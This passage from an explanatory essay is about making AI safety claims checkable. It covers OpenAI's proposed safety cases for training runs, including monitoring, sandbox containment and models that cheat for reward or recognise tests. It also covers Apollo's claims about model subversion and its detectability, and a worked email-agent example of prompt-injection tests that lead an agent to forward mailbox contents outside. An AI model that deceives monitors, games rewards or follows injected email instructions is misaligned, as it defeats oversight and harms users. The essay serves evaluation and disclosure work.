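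| The vendor's engineers may write weaker attacks than strangers do | The step from tests to real use | A consultant wrote 400 new attacks, and 3 succeeded | Partly answered; "none" becomes "fewer than 2%" |
| Some customers let the agent open attachments | The claim that customers run what the vendor tested | None | Open; the claim now excludes these customers |

A vendor can release a system with an open defeater, but it has to narrow the claim or publish the doubt. A reply to a defeater also needs evidence of its own. If the engineer in the first row read the replies in a hurry, that is a new defeater. Srivastava applies the same rule to repairs, since every change meant to make a system safer is a new claim about how it behaves, and someone has to test that claim too.

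### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.) Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI models become more complex in unforeseen ways at each new level of capability.

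The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical part, which has three pillars:

- Alignment: developers review the training tasks so that cheating doesn't earn rewards, track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block progress. Automated graders don't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so training gives it less reason to disguise that reasoning.
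- Containment: developers use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox that holds it, and also attack every service the model could reach.
- Monitoring: a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. Agents' transcripts go into storage that nobody can overwrite.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of the model, inside or outside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlines the operational part, which includes written dissents, an account of the remaining risk, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would be far ahead of current practice, but that everything on the list still wouldn't make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

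His point is reasonable, because most of the items are tasks. A month of attacks on a sandbox supports a claim about containment only if the developer also states how skilled the attackers were, what they found and how small the chance of escape has to be. The blocking thresholds come closest to what a safety case needs, because they specify in advance which result would stop the run.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from sandboxed research to internal use to release. Four outside organisations signed agreements to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims listed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out,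 that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims depend on each other. A clean record of internal use is good evidence for the third claim only if monitors would have noticed an attempt, which is roughly the fourth claim. If the fourth fails, the third loses most of its support, even though nobody has seen a model attempt anything.

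### What a checkable claim contains

Few buyers will read a whole safety case, so the published claim must include the essentials. Eight fields cover most of what a reader needs to check the claim. The last column continues the invented example.

| Field | What to state | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Model, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards | Version 4.2, which can read, draft and forward mail |
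| Harm and conditions | An event that someone can observe, the attacker, and the highest acceptable rate | Sends mailbox contents to an outside address; strangers who get one attempt; fewer than 2% |
| Test and its origin | Who wrote the test, and whether the developer trained on it | 400 emails by the vendor's engineers; not used in training |
| Trials and result | Attempts, failures and an upper bound | 400 trials, no failures; below 0.75% if the trials were independent |
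| Who ran it | The team and the date | The vendor's security staff, March 2026 |
| Who has checked it | The outsider, what she did and what she could see | Nobody |
| What nobody tested | Known gaps | Attachments, languages other than English, repeated attempts |
| What ends it | Changes and a date | A new model, instructions, tools or permissions; otherwise 30 September 2026 |

The field on outside checking should list the evaluator's access, because an evaluator's title can mislead. OpenAI calls the four organisations assessing it "embedded assessors", and its chief executive had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none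 could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

For the last field, Srivastava suggests grading changes so that a small one doesn't invalidate all the evidence. If the 400 trials depend critically on the model, a patch to the model requires a person to review the evidence, a minor update requires a new test, and a major update invalidates the evidence. Evidence that depends only marginally on the model would need at most a review, even after a major update. These defaults are untested and don't account for many small patches that add up to a large change.

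Two published schemes call for similar information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone cause harm with chemistry or biology. It builds on a checklist by co-author Righetti and on shortcomings its lead authors kept finding in developers' reports. A report gets 1 point for each criterion it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it doesn't meet.

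*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from that spring with the STREAM standard. The developers published their reports before the standard existed, so a low mark wouldn't mean that anyone had ignored it. The comparison was partly meant to find out which recommendations are hard to follow.

STREAM covers only dangerous-capability tests in one domain, while the eight fields would also fit a claim about leaked invoices or a company's certificate. A total score can also hide which details are missing, because two half-satisfied criteria count as much as one satisfied criterion, even if the missing halves are what a reader needs most.

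*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) rates any public safety claim from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories. Safeguards and the risk that remains after them carry the most weight (18 of 100). The categories also cover who made the decision, who can challenge it and what happens if a model crosses a threshold. The eight fields leave these out, but they explicitly include the number of trials and a bound, which have no separate category in Samadi's scheme.

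Samadi also rates confidence in the evidence separately from the documentation score. Confidence is high if the methods and thresholds are public and outsiders have seriously challenged or replicated the work. It is medium if readers can inspect the methods but key evidence remains internal, and low if the claim rests mainly on redacted, unspecified or promised evidence. As a demonstration, Samadi scores OpenAI's published commitment to disclose test results for major releases at 61 out of 100, with medium confidence. The commitment is fairly clear, but it can't show that any particular model's safeguards work.

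This separation is worth keeping because the email vendor could fill in all eight fields perfectly for a weak test. But the confidence label mainly reflects how much outsiders can see and check, so a weak test might still earn a high label if it is public and several people have repeated it.

### The email agent's three statements

The vendor's first statement was that the agent is secure because none of 400 attacks succeeded. While the evidence is only self-reported, the vendor could write:

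> In March 2026, our engineers wrote 400 hostile emails, 40 in each of ten categories, and sent them to version 4.2 of our agent, which could forward mail. The agent did not send mailbox contents to an outside address in any of the 400 trials. If the trials were independent, its failure rate on emails like these is below 0.75% at 95% confidence. No outsider has checked this result. We did not test attachments, languages other than English or repeated attempts. This claim expires on 30 September 2026, or earlier if we change the model, instructions, tools or permissions.

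After a consultant has reproduced the result, the vendor replaces the sentence about outsiders:

> In April, a consultant we paid sent the same 400 emails to the same version and scored them with our script. She also counted no failures. She did not write new attacks or examine the script.

The bound stays at 0.75%. The vendor can't claim 800 trials, because the consultant sent the same emails again.

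Suppose she then writes her own attacks and 3 succeed. The vendor now has to report both tests:

> In May, the consultant wrote 400 new emails and scored the results herself. Version 4.2 sent mailbox contents to an outside address in 3 of her trials and in none of our 400. Both results are consistent with a failure rate below 2% on the kinds of email tested. The gaps and end date stated above still apply.

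This looks worse in an advertisement than the first version, although the evidence behind it is better. External verification would allow a further step:

> In July, an auditor examined all our tests of version 4.2, including unpublished ones, together with the agent's code and our customers' settings. She confirmed that version 4.2, with our standard permissions, sends mailbox contents to an outside address in response to fewer than 2% of hostile emails of the kinds tested. This finding does not apply to the one customer in seven who has given the agent wider permissions. The gaps and end date stated above still apply.

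Even the verified claim isn't very reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying, so the buyer may want the approved-address list as well.

The other two statements change as follows:

| Stage | "Covers 10 out of 10 risks" | The certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | "By our own classification, our tests of version 4.2 relate to eight of the ten risks on the list. We have not tested for tampered components. The risk from messages between agents does not arise, because this agent works alone." | "Our internal audit found that our AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. It did not test the agent." |
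| Reproduced | "A consultant applied our classification rules to the same tests and also counted eight." | "A consultant repeated the audit with our checklist and the same records, and reached the same conclusion. She did not test the agent." |
| Replicated | "Using her own rules, the consultant found that our tests relate to seven risks. She judged that our tests for the eighth, memory poisoning, do not address it." | "She repeated the audit with her own checklist and a new sample of records, and reached the same conclusion. She did not test the agent." |
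| Externally verified | "An auditor with access to our test records and the agent's design confirmed that we tested version 4.2 for seven of the ten risks. This does not show how well the agent resists them." | "An accredited certifier examined our records and interviewed our staff, and certified our management system for the activities and sites named on the certificate. It did not test the agent." |

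The vendor really does hold a certificate, so its third statement already belongs in the bottom row.

### Which words need a qualifier

A vendor with only self-reported evidence can write "in our own tests" and "we observed". Once an outsider has reproduced the result, the vendor can add that the outsider "obtained the same result with our tests". "Independently tested" would still mislead, since most readers will assume that the outsider used their own tests. That phrase is fair after a replication, in which the outsider does use their own tests, provided that the vendor reports the outsider's numbers. "Verified" is accurate only if an outsider had enough access to judge the claim, and the word should be followed by the claim that was verified.

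The words "secure", "compliant" and "covers" always need more detail. A claim that a system is "secure" needs a specific harm, attacker and version. A claim that it is "compliant" needs a named requirement, a scope, and the person or body that judged it. A claim that uses "covers" needs a description of what was done, such as "we ran at least one test for each".

Some projects enforce rules like these. The *Evidence Claims Policy* of AGILAB, an open-source project hosted by the technology company Thales, pairs forbidden phrases with replacements. Contributors may not write "tamper-proof", but may write "tamper-evident" if the software includes a tool that recomputes the files' digital fingerprints. "Full audit trail" becomes a "bounded evidence trail" for the documented workflow. Anyone who adds a public claim about evidence must update the policy in the same change as the code or file that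 supports the claim.

Rewording a claim does not always improve it. AGILAB suggests replacing "EU AI Act compliant" with "designed toward auditability and reproducible engineering evidence". The new wording is more modest, but it describes an intention, so hardly any finding could refute it. A checkable alternative would name one article of the Act and describe the evidence that bears on it.

### A sentence from OpenAI

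The same fields apply to a real claim. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI writes, "We now monitor frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings". It adds that this includes every internal deployment where models use tools.

This sentence is fairly careful. OpenAI wrote "most" for the broader group and used "all" only for a narrower one, in which an agent can do more damage. A reader could refute the claim about "all" by finding a single internal deployment with tools and no monitoring. The post's date makes the meaning of "now" clear enough.

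The sentence doesn't name the models, and "most" could mean 51% of settings or 99%. It also doesn't specify a harm, because it describes where monitors run rather than what they catch. In the surrounding text, OpenAI explains that good monitoring depends on whether a model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour, which the company evaluates during training and before deployment. It also presents monitoring as one of four layers of protection. Relying on several layers is sensible, because an alert achieves little if staff let the test continue, as they did before the Hugging Face intrusion.

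A fuller version might read as follows, with blanks for figures that only OpenAI could supply: "On 18 November 2026, monitors read all internal sessions in which models A and B used tools, and __% of external sessions. In a test with __ planted violations, the monitors flagged __, and staff stopped __ before any harm occurred. No outsider has checked these figures." Expecting this much detail in every sentence of a post for general readers would be unreasonable, but a link to a page with the figures would be enough.

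### Objections

Buyers may find such detailed statements useless, since the first rewritten one runs to about 100 words and a competitor will simply write "secure" in its brochure. A vendor could put a short version first, such as "Resisted 400 of our own attack emails (version 4.2, March 2026, not independently checked)", and link to the full fields. Evidence from medicine suggests that people can use such information if someone presents it well. In a randomised trial published in 2009, Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch gave some participants a simple table of two heartburn drugs' benefits and side effects, in place of part of the usual advertisements. Of those who got the table, 68% chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of the others. Choosing software is a different task, though, and a vendor has more reason than a researcher to choose flattering rows for the table.

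Disclosure can also help attackers. If the vendor announces that it never tested attachments, attackers may well start using them. The vendor could tell customers about the gap confidentially and publish it after fixing it, or switch attachments off until it has tested them. It rarely has to publish the attacks themselves. Samadi accepts redaction as long as readers can still identify the kind of claim, the class of evidence, the threat, the threshold, who decided and whether any risk remains. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the omission affects its conclusions. For claims about weapons, even a general description of what a test missed could be dangerous, so some of those claims will have to remain hard for the public to check.

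A more serious worry is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to believe it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that mattered, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying and treated the work as paperwork.

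Defeaters and written dissents are meant to counter this, but a team can fill its list with objections it already knows how to answer. It probably helps if someone with no stake in the release adds defeaters, and if the developer can't close one without that person's agreement. The Nimrod accident shows that a system can have a structured safety argument and still contain a fatal fault that could have been found. We can't tell from one accident how often safety cases go wrong, or whether recorded defeaters would have prevented this one.

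Developers can also fill in the eight fields without exercising judgement. Samadi expects that a developer could mention all eight categories of the audit framework without producing better evidence, and so gives credit for the connections between them. For example, a threshold has to lead to a decision, and a safeguard has to change the remaining risk. A reviewer must still judge whether those connections are real, and one way is to ask what the developer did differently because of an entry. If the email vendor lists attachments under "what nobody tested" but still sells the agent to process attached invoices, the entry hasn't changed what the vendor does.
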